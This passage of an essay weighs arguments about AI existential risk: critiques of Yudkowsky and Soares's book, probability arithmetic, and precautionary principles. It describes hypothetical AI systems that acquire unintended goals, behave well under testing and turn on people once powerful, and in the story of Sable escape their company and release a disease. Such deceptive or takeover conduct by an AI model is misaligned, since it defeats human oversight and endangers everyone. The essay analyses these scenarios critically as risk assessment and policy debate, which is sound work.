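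The rest of Szilard's story also gives some support to the view that intelligence isn't enough. Szilard had the idea in a day but didn't know which element would work, so he tested various candidates. According to Physics Today (1976), he had not quite reached uranium when he heard, in January 1939, that other scientists had discovered that it splits. He had been searching for more than five years, and the answer came from someone else's experiment.

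Rutherford and Bethe were about equally confident, so confidence doesn't distinguish a good dismissal from a bad one. Bethe calculated what a particular reaction would do and found that it fell far short. Rutherford knew of no way to get useful energy from atoms, but he didn't know that none existed. AI100's panel was in Rutherford's position when it wrote that superhuman robots were probably impossible, and so is Deutsch when he guesses that general AI is a very long way off. They could still be right, but nobody has ruled out superintelligence the way Bethe ruled out the nitrogen reaction.

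## Arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain

People who are sure that AI will kill everyone may be making Rutherford's mistake if their only evidence is that nobody has found a way to control a superintelligence. They are more open to the charge of claiming to know the future than anyone else who worries about AI. The best known of them are Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Soares, its president, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

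The book's title leaves out a condition. The full claim, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, is that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. So it doesn't cover a world in which governments stop the research, as the two want, or in which people spend decades learning to do it safely. The book is more hopeful than a post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" without attaching any condition. Kraus (2025) recalls the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

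The condition is vague, though. If researchers learned to control superintelligence next year, a defender of the book could say that their understanding was no longer anything like the present one, so the claim still stood. The claim is definite only for companies that build a superintelligence soon, with roughly today's methods.

### The steps

Once somebody has built the machine, the argument has about six steps.

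1. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
3. What it wants will differ from what its makers intended.
4. Keeping people alive is not the best way to satisfy almost any of those wants.
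5. A superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would defeat them.
6. People get only one attempt. A method that works on weaker systems may fail on the first one able to kill everyone, and nobody would be left to try again.

Most of the book is about the third step. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in the same way. One of their examples, which Alexander retells in *Book Review*, is a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In a version with one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those instead.

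Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the system and change it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, adds that companies train AI on human writing, which is full of human values. Collier also doubts that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how companies grow AI today, because he had already reached it in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand.

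Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, thinks human approval is a poor target anyway. He writes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that if slaveholders had trained an AI by rewarding the answers they liked, it would have learned to argue for slavery. That AI would have been terrible, but the slaveholders would presumably have survived it. An AI can have bad values without any reason to kill everyone, so the fourth step needs its own argument.

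Yudkowsky and Soares support it by considering whether a superintelligence might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, and arguing that it could always find something better. They also argue that people would be a nuisance, since they might build a rival superintelligence. But the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving people alone, and would need to care about them only slightly to do so. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim, made in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it won't care about people "even a little".

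### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of the objection that nobody can predict the future. In the supplement's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they say they have no idea when superintelligence will arrive. When Szilard warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, and two years later they expected it in 2033. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome easy to predict, and on the same page they write, "We know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous."

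Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody can predict which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can work out where each molecule will go when an ice cube drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. The supplement's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* updates Yudkowsky's Kasparov example with the chess program Stockfish.

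These examples are sound because people know which endpoints are possible, how likely the process is to reach each one, and that nobody is interfering. Physicists know that nearly every possible arrangement of the molecules in the glass is lukewarm water, and that nothing about the way molecules collide favours the rare exceptions. The lottery company draws its numbers at random from a known range, though the prediction fails if the player has bribed the person who draws them. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2^60, which is less than one in a billion billion.

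Some critics accept that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, but they question whether this applies to superintelligence. A chemist can predict how a reaction will end without following the steps, because theory and many experiments show where such reactions settle. Nobody has a comparable theory or any experiments for the world after superintelligence. Even if that world did settle into a predictable state, it would take more evidence to show that the state has no people in it. The critics also find the comparison with Stockfish too loose. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. A world with superintelligence might contain many AI systems with different aims, and some could get what they wanted without killing anyone. These critics object to the confidence that catastrophe will follow, but they don't deny that superintelligence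 is possible or that people should be careful about building it.

Their second complaint is better. A good theory of how things will end usually also predicts something about what happens along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month, and a climate forecast for 2100 comes with one for 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares do make one prediction that people can check early, that trained systems will develop wants nobody intended. But they also think a system could behave well in every test and still turn on people once it was strong enough. If good behaviour in today's systems is therefore only weak evidence against their view, bad behaviour can't be strong evidence for it. Collier accuses them of using facts about current AI when the facts help and falling back on pure reasoning when they don't.

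### Eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Soares reject an argument they often hear, that the sensible probability of catastrophe is somewhere in the middle because optimists have hopeful stories and pessimists have frightening ones. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could write hundreds of stories in which this comes true and hundreds in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the odds even. The prediction is too specific to come true unless whoever is steering the world wants it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good future with superintelligence is specific in the same way.

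Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is useless, for the same reason that counting scenarios about Alexander's starship is. But calling an outcome narrow is also a kind of counting, because it compares the number of good futures with the number of bad ones and leaves out how likely each is. Hardly any of the ways to arrange a tonne of steel, glass and rubber make a car, yet car factories reliably make cars. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they accept that the whales could be purple if someone powerful were trying to make them so. Whether AI companies can steer their systems as reliably as a factory shapes steel is the third step again, and the whale example doesn't help to settle it.

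The supplement's summary of the argument ends with the claim that most of the directions an AI could go in "aren't good". That is a better reason to expect a bad outcome than to expect everyone to die. People might instead survive with very little power, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

### One attempt or many

Collier mainly disputes the sixth step. Collier thinks near-certainty requires a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself and jumps from below human ability to far above it at almost everything. Lessons from earlier systems would then be of little use. If AI improves more gradually, people get many attempts with systems that are dangerous but can't yet kill everyone. The book covers fast takeoff in two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on it.

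The book's three-chapter story does seem to depend on it. An AI called Sable becomes much cleverer through a new technique, escapes from its company and releases a disease that causes cancer. People desperate for cures then give it more and more computing power. Alexander complains that the technique is an extra assumption that happens to make one AI dangerous all at once, whereas most of the field expects several competing AIs to improve over years.

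Kraus finds the people in the story as implausible as the technique. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics when the book came out, but its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus was right that this is unrealistic, since companies and government institutes do test new models for dangerous abilities, but testing helps only if people act on the results.

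Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to test safely works under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, because however gradual progress is, some system will be the first that could kill everyone. But if progress were gradual, that system would be more like the last one people tested, so the tests would be more informative. First attempts also have a mixed record, since the first six missions to Mars failed but the first atomic bomb worked.

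### The arithmetic of confidence

If a catastrophe requires all six steps, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Someone who is 90% sure of each step should be only 53% sure of the conclusion (0.9^6). To be 95% sure of it, they would have to be about 99.1% sure of each step.

If there are several separate routes to catastrophe and any one is enough, each additional route makes catastrophe more likely. With three independent routes that each have a 30% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7^3, or about 34%.

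| What the catastrophe takes | Chance of each | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of six steps | 90% | 53% |
| All of six steps | 99% | 94% |
| Any of three independent routes | 30% | 66% |
| Any of nine independent routes | 30% | 96% |

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the first kind of calculation in a review of the book. The review lists five things that could save humanity and gives the probability that each would work if the ones before it failed.

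- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods do (70%).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting the systems down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The book's claim is about what happens if somebody builds the machine, so the first item doesn't belong in a test of it. Leaving that item out raises the answer only to 2.9%. Bentham's Bulldog still calls a 2.6% risk insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

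In reply, Harms accuses the blogger of what Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. This includes the mistake that Nate Silver probably made about Trump's nomination. People also tend to give each stage a middling probability, which makes any outcome look unlikely if there are enough stages, and they leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog does give a separate 8% chance to people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which brings the total to about one in ten.

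Harms shows how easily the same trick can make doom look likely. Humanity would have to survive superintelligence every year for a century, so someone who gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival ends up with a 63% chance of doom. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar error with routes to catastrophe. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance, the total is 65%, but if each really has a 1% chance, the total is under 10%.

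Critics think AI would have to overcome a series of obstacles to kill everyone, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have to overcome a series of obstacles to survive. Both ways of multiplying are valid, and with consistent probabilities they give the same answer, since the chance that every safeguard fails is one minus the chance that at least one works. The estimates differ because people choose probabilities between 10% and 90% whenever they are unsure, which favours whichever outcome they have described as needing only one step in a long list to fail.

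The other weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. The total chance from three 30% routes is 66% if they are independent, 30% if they would all happen only in the same circumstances, and 90% if no two could happen together. Policy can also link the routes. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers but adds to the danger that a few people will gain too much power.

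### If the argument is flawed

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raised the physicists' very low estimates of danger, and it also lowers very high ones. Suppose the argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe if it is sound. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and would put the danger at 10% in that case. The reader's estimate should then be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 81%, so the estimated chance of survival rises from 1% to about 19%. To stay above 95%, the reader would have to put the chance of a flaw below about 4.5%, which would take a lot of confidence in an argument that has six disputed steps and concerns a machine that doesn't exist.

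Yudkowsky's record is a reason to trust his predictions less. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Yudkowsky's old claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks, which all the leading AI systems now use, would achieve much, though he has admitted that mistake. Shariatmadari fairly adds that someone can be a serial doom-monger "and still be right".

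*Book review* (2025), on the blog Bayesian Investor, recommends reading the book with a rule of Arthur C. Clarke's in mind. According to the rule, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to say that something is possible, and very probably wrong to say that something is impossible. On this reading, the book's warnings about what AI could do are sound, but its dismissals of some safety strategies are overconfident.

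Harms thinks critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence have misread their book. He says it argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. In his view, the two became so pessimistic by looking for solutions for many years without finding any, and a reader who feels as sure as they do after one short book has made an error. This is sensible advice, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe the outcome as an easy call, which is a claim about how sure people can be. Years of failure by a small group also show that a problem is hard, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody will solve it.

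According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even fifty-fifty odds of catastrophe would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. If so, the gap between 81% and 99% hardly affects the case for acting, though it matters more for which actions people choose. Some ordinary safety research may be working if the chance of survival is 19%, but at 1% it looks like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid, which is how Alexander describes MIRI's opinion of it.

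### How far this is from the usual warning

Most people who warn about AI put the chance of catastrophe far below 99%. Alexander writes that most people in AI safety put it at something like 5%, 15% or 30%. He guesses that MIRI's figure is between 95% and 99%, and his own is below 25%. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a claim Kraus calls premature. Mowshowitz admires *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but would put "probably" before "dies". The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%.

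Reviewers disagree about whether such a prominent extreme claim helps more moderate warnings. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser in the White House, endorsed the book as a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly" annihilate humanity, and he might not have said that about a more hesitant book. An estimate of 20% also sounds moderate next to one of 99%. But Transformer's *Book Review* concludes that the book's flaws keep it from being the effective warning people need. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and finds only thought experiments and unexamined premises.

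That is a fair demand to make of someone who says 99%, but a poor reply to someone who says 5%. Readers may miss the difference and dismiss the more cautious estimate too. Michael Nielsen describes a similar mistake in *ASI existential risk*. Many people find it implausible that an AI would go rogue, so they dismiss existential risk from AI altogether, although people could also use a powerful AI to make terrible weapons. A reader who finds a flaw in one of the six steps has a good reason to reject near-certainty, but would need to find a much larger flaw to conclude that the risk is too small to investigate.

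## Precautionary principles and their critics

Many people think the risk from AI is too large to ignore but have no figure for it that others would accept. Someone who puts the risk between 0.1% and 30% can't decide from that range alone whether to pause AI development, so they need a further rule for choosing. The best-known candidates are precautionary principles, which allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a danger.

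The precautionary principle owes a lot to regret over past failures to act on warnings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) mentions versions of the principle in at least fourteen international documents.

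### Weak and strong forms

The most quoted weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which came out of a United Nations conference. It bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

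The weak form of the precautionary principle requires little. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a government could comply while taking no precautions, as long as it gave some excuse other than uncertainty. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak form.

But the weak form does rule out an excuse people often make about AI, that governments should wait because nobody knows what will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel reads the weak form as barring governments from using any decision method that leaves them doing nothing whenever they lack information. Cost-benefit analysis is such a method if it can't start without numerical probabilities.

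The term "cost-effective" limits the weak form, though, because nobody can tell whether a measure is worth its cost without some idea of how much harm it would prevent. A rough idea is enough to judge a cheap measure, but not to judge whether to halt AI development.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the best-known strong form of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. Under it, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens to harm human health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

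In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement that applies something like the strong form to AI. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely. The people who want to build superintelligence would have to convince scientists that it is safe, without anyone first having to prove that it is dangerous.

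The strong form of the precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they build it. The physicists Giddings and Mangano did roughly that for the Large Hadron Collider. No AI company has a comparable argument for superintelligence, so for now the strong form amounts to a ban on it.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle partly because it makes companies research the risks of their own products. A company has little reason to look for dangers unless ignorance of them counts against it. But this incentive works only if the company has some chance of proving its product safe. Otherwise, it will do better to move abroad or hire lobbyists.

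### What any version has to specify

Turner and Hartzell explain that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. Each version specifies what damage matters, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and how to respond.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
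| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if the causes are partly unknown | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Harms up to human extinction | No scientific consensus that development is safe | Prohibit development until there is one, and public support |

The main problem with a precautionary principle is deciding how much evidence of danger it should require. If the slightest hint is enough, the principle applies to nearly everything people do, but if it requires solid evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases that people wanted it for. The philosopher David Resnik tries to avoid both problems by asking for reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good fit with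 what people already know, even if it is very unlikely. The warning about AI probably passes this test, because it includes a mechanism that critics can examine.

People who agree that a threat is plausible may still mean different things by precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing it afterwards. For AI, these could mean a ban, better testing, an off switch and a compensation fund, respectively, though a fund would not help after human extinction. They also ask how anyone can choose the most effective precaution without understanding the causes of the harm, as people must in these cases.

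### Jonas on doom and bliss

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early argument for treating bad prospects differently from good ones. In a passage from *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984) that Turner and Hartzell quote, Jonas proposed that people give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". Jonas worried that people would otherwise treat uncertainty about the distant effects of technology as a reason to neglect their duties to the future. (Deutsch, presumably, would heed neither prophecy.)

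Jonas doesn't explain how much greater the heed should be, as Turner and Hartzell complain. It is also unclear whether his rule is about what to believe or what to do. It would be a poor rule about belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs, and may do more harm than good by acting on them.

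The precautionary principle makes more sense as a rule about action than as a rule about belief. A doctor who suspects meningitis may give antibiotics before the test results arrive, without believing that the patient probably has it. Stephen John similarly argues that scientists and regulators need different standards of evidence, because scientists seek the truth while regulators mainly try to prevent harm. On this reading, a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% should keep saying 2%, and a government may still prepare for one.

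### Choosing the least bad worst case

Unlike Jonas's rule, which is too vague to pick out an option, maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can let companies build a superintelligence now or make them wait until somebody has shown how to control it. The values in this table are made up, and higher is better.

| | It can be controlled | It can't be controlled | Worst outcome |
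|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wait | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who followed maximin would wait. They would still wait if the 100 were a million, or if the chance of losing control were one in a trillion, because maximin ignores probabilities and how good the good outcomes are. Someone who maximised expected value would build now if the chance of losing control were below about 5.7%.

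Maximin is too cautious to be right in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Choosing the first, as maximin requires, means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls.

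- People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions fairly well. With superintelligence, extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and estimates of its probability are unreliable. People who accept the warning will also think the outcome realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might cure will care a great deal about the gains, even if a healthy person in a rich country may not. Maximin also guarantees a decent minimum only if waiting is safe, which Cowen denies.

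In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive in four situations, but in some of them, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing. Maximin makes the most difference when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein considers that situation in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), where he notes that some people think AI creates an uncertain risk of human extinction and asks how to respond if they are right.

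Sunstein's own version of the principle is narrower than Wingspread's. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians delay when they would have to pay for precautions now but the benefits would come much later. And sometimes there are no probabilities to use. The first two would apply even if everyone knew the probabilities, so they are reasons to do cost-benefit analysis properly, and only the third is a reason to look for another rule.

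The website Lawfare has published an argument for a maximin approach to regulating AI, under which governments should regulate a new technology that creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" without waiting until they can quantify the costs and benefits. But somebody has to judge that the risk is nontrivial, and a person who thinks it is one in a billion will disagree. So regulators who follow this approach still need a rough estimate of the probability, though not a precise one.

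Maximin also requires a list of each option's possible outcomes, and people can't list everything that might happen with a technology nobody has built. The list for building superintelligence already includes extinction, so a missing outcome may not change much. An omission could matter more for waiting, which looks safe partly because fewer people have tried to imagine how it could go wrong.

Maximin isn't the only cautious rule. In one of Hansson's examples, a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without it or die anyway. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

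| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under another rule, minimax regret, they should add the chemical. This rule compares each option with the best that people could have done in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out only 5 worse than doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. A government that has decided to be cautious about AI would still have to choose between these two rules.

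### Risking ruin again and again

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, and four co-authors argued for a precautionary principle that applies only to ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They wanted it to apply to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they thought a nuclear accident would do more limited harm.

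Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin grows with repetition. A 1% chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who takes that chance 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving (0.99^100), and after 500 times the chance is below 1%. Gamblers who make many small bets can expect good and bad luck to roughly even out, but a gambler who has lost everything can't keep betting to win it back. So people can't justify a risk of ruin for a benefit if they would accept the same bargain every time someone offered it.

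The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each period brings a separate risk, as in Russian roulette when the player spins the cylinder before every shot. A 1% subjective probability may instead reflect doubt about whether something is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a technology kills everyone on first use and a 99% chance that it is harmless. The chance of surviving 100 uses is then 99%. The risk may also shrink as people learn. If it starts at 1% and halves with each use, they have about a 98% chance of surviving however long they continue.

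AI probably involves both risks that arise anew with each model and risks that depend on a single unknown fact. Each more capable model partly brings a new risk, because the good behaviour of the last one proves little about the next. But if there is some undiscovered reason why a superintelligence would never turn on people, that reason will apply every time. Taleb's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat each step in AI development as if it were the only one, but it doesn't justify raising a guess of 1% to near-certain doom.

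### Does precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein's best-known criticism is that the strong form leads "in no direction at all". Whatever a government does, including nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. If the government may not do anything until somebody has shown that it is safe, it cannot allow AI, ban it, or adopt any policy in between. A ban might leave a disease uncured, for example, so the principle would forbid the ban.

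In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein explains why many people nevertheless think the principle gives them guidance. They notice some risks and overlook others. Losses bother them more than missed gains, and they tend to believe that nature is harmless and new technology isn't. They worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and think about how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is. They also neglect the side effects of regulation. Some of this fits AI rather well, since people who have seen films about murderous robots can picture that danger more easily than the harm from a drug arriving four years late. But the same habits can also make people complacent about human extinction, because there is no past case for them to recall.

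The economist Alan Randall has replied that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the principle. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, describes a strong form without the usual limit to serious or irreversible damage. The risks of acting and not acting are also rarely equal. If the principle applied only to existential catastrophes, opponents of a ban on superintelligence couldn't invoke it just because the ban would slow medical research. They would have to argue that the ban made an existential catastrophe more likely.

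Manson's objection works even against a principle that covers only catastrophes. He considers a version, which he calls the catastrophe principle, that requires precautions whenever an activity could possibly lead to a catastrophe. But the precautions could possibly lead to one too. (Critics of Pascal's wager similarly reply that some god might punish people for believing.)

Maximin can select a different option if the table about superintelligence gains a column for a plague that only a superintelligence could have stopped. If the plague is worth −1,100 to a world that waited, waiting has the worst possible outcome, so maximin selects building now. If the plague is worth −900, maximin selects waiting again. The choice therefore depends on which imagined disaster someone rates as worse.

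Critics of precautionary principles object that one can also imagine a precaution causing a catastrophe. The best reply is to raise the knowledge threshold, so that a catastrophe counts only if there is a credible account of how it could happen. This rules out most of the catastrophes that precautions are imagined to cause. For example, nobody has a credible account of how inspecting AI systems before their release would kill everyone.

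The plague is harder to exclude, because pandemics happen and someone could deliberately design a bad one. A government would then have to ask whether humanity is more likely to die from a superintelligence or for lack of one. It might be able to answer without putting a number on either, much as an engineer can tell which of two bridges is more likely to collapse. A precautionary principle can work without precise probabilities if it has a sensible knowledge threshold, but people still have to judge which dangers are more likely.

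### The cost of waiting

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objects to precaution even when it risks no catastrophe of its own. He defends "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new technologies by default and deals with problems as they appear. He argues that if governments base policy on worst cases, the best cases will never arrive. People can die when a useful technology is delayed or never arrives. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and can sue, but people who die because a good drug came late usually never learn that the delay harmed them.

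Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI and how people use it. This is reasonable for most uses of AI. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, some people will suffer and others will learn to check. But people can't learn from their own extinction, so being unable to foresee which harms a system will cause is also a reason to be careful with systems that could do harm on that scale.

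The main reply to Thierer is that waiting only postpones most of the benefits of AI. A cure that comes ten years late is too late for those who died in the meantime, but it can still help people afterward, while extinction would prevent all later cures. This is a strong argument for delay that makes a catastrophe less likely. It doesn't justify delay that achieves nothing, or a permanent refusal. Deaths from waiting, unlike the catastrophe, are also close to certain if AI turns out to be as good at medicine as its makers hope.

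Narayanan and Kapoor's more flexible standard allows for both considerations. It requires a stronger justification for precaution than for a response to past harm. That justification has to outweigh the lost innovations Thierer describes, among other things, but those losses don't rule out precaution in advance.

### Safety measures that make failure worse

Thierer thinks precautions sacrifice too much. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI is an existential threat and argue that safety measures may increase the danger.

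In one thought experiment, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. A kind spectator should refuse to give it to her. Proponents of this argument think the same reasoning applies to AI.

1. AI will at some point fail badly. They suggest counting an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
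2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the consequences to be.
3. With safety measures, people should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

So people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous every year.

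An optimist will deny that a bad failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, such as regulators and off switches. Keeping a powerful system safe also requires precision, while the system can do damage at random. And even if people use AI to improve safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous, the balance between the two will fluctuate. Safety needs to fall behind only once for a bad failure to happen, and the later it does, the worse the failure will be, because AI will have become more dangerous.

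These are good reasons to expect failures, but not to be certain that one is unavoidable, and the argument depends on near certainty. Suppose that without safety measures AI is sure to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that with them there is a 60% chance of a disaster that kills 15,000. The measures make the disaster 50% deadlier, but the expected number of deaths falls from 10,000 to 9,000. In general, safety measures are worth having if they reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than they increase the damage.

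The argument also stops working at the top of the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues grant in a footnote that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, the argument applies only up to a height that might be fatal. Once an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a later failure is no worse than an earlier one, and people get to live in the meantime. (They reply that there may be no limit, since an AI could torture people as well as kill them.)

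The spectator could also advise the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues compare climbing with chalk and climbing without it, but if a fall is certain and gets worse with height, it is sensible to stop climbing. They do mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. So their argument may support the strictest precautions but count against the mild ones that companies prefer.

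The argument is most convincing when applied to particular safety measures. A method that makes AI reliable enough to sell, but not to run a power grid, may lead people to let it run one. An AI that seems safe will also attract investment, which could bring more dangerous systems sooner. By contrast, a vaccine or an evacuation plan limits damage without doing much to advance AI. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to such measures unless they encourage faster development.

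### The urn of inventions

Many of these disagreements depend on whether new technology makes humanity safer. Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. The white balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but if the urn contains one and they keep drawing, they probably will. They couldn't put it back, because nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

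According to Walker's summary, Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless governments adopt unprecedented policing or global governance. Destructive technologies get cheaper, and a large population will always include a few people willing to use them.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. This is very like a black ball. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. But before anyone understood nuclear physics, it would have sounded absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US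 Navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

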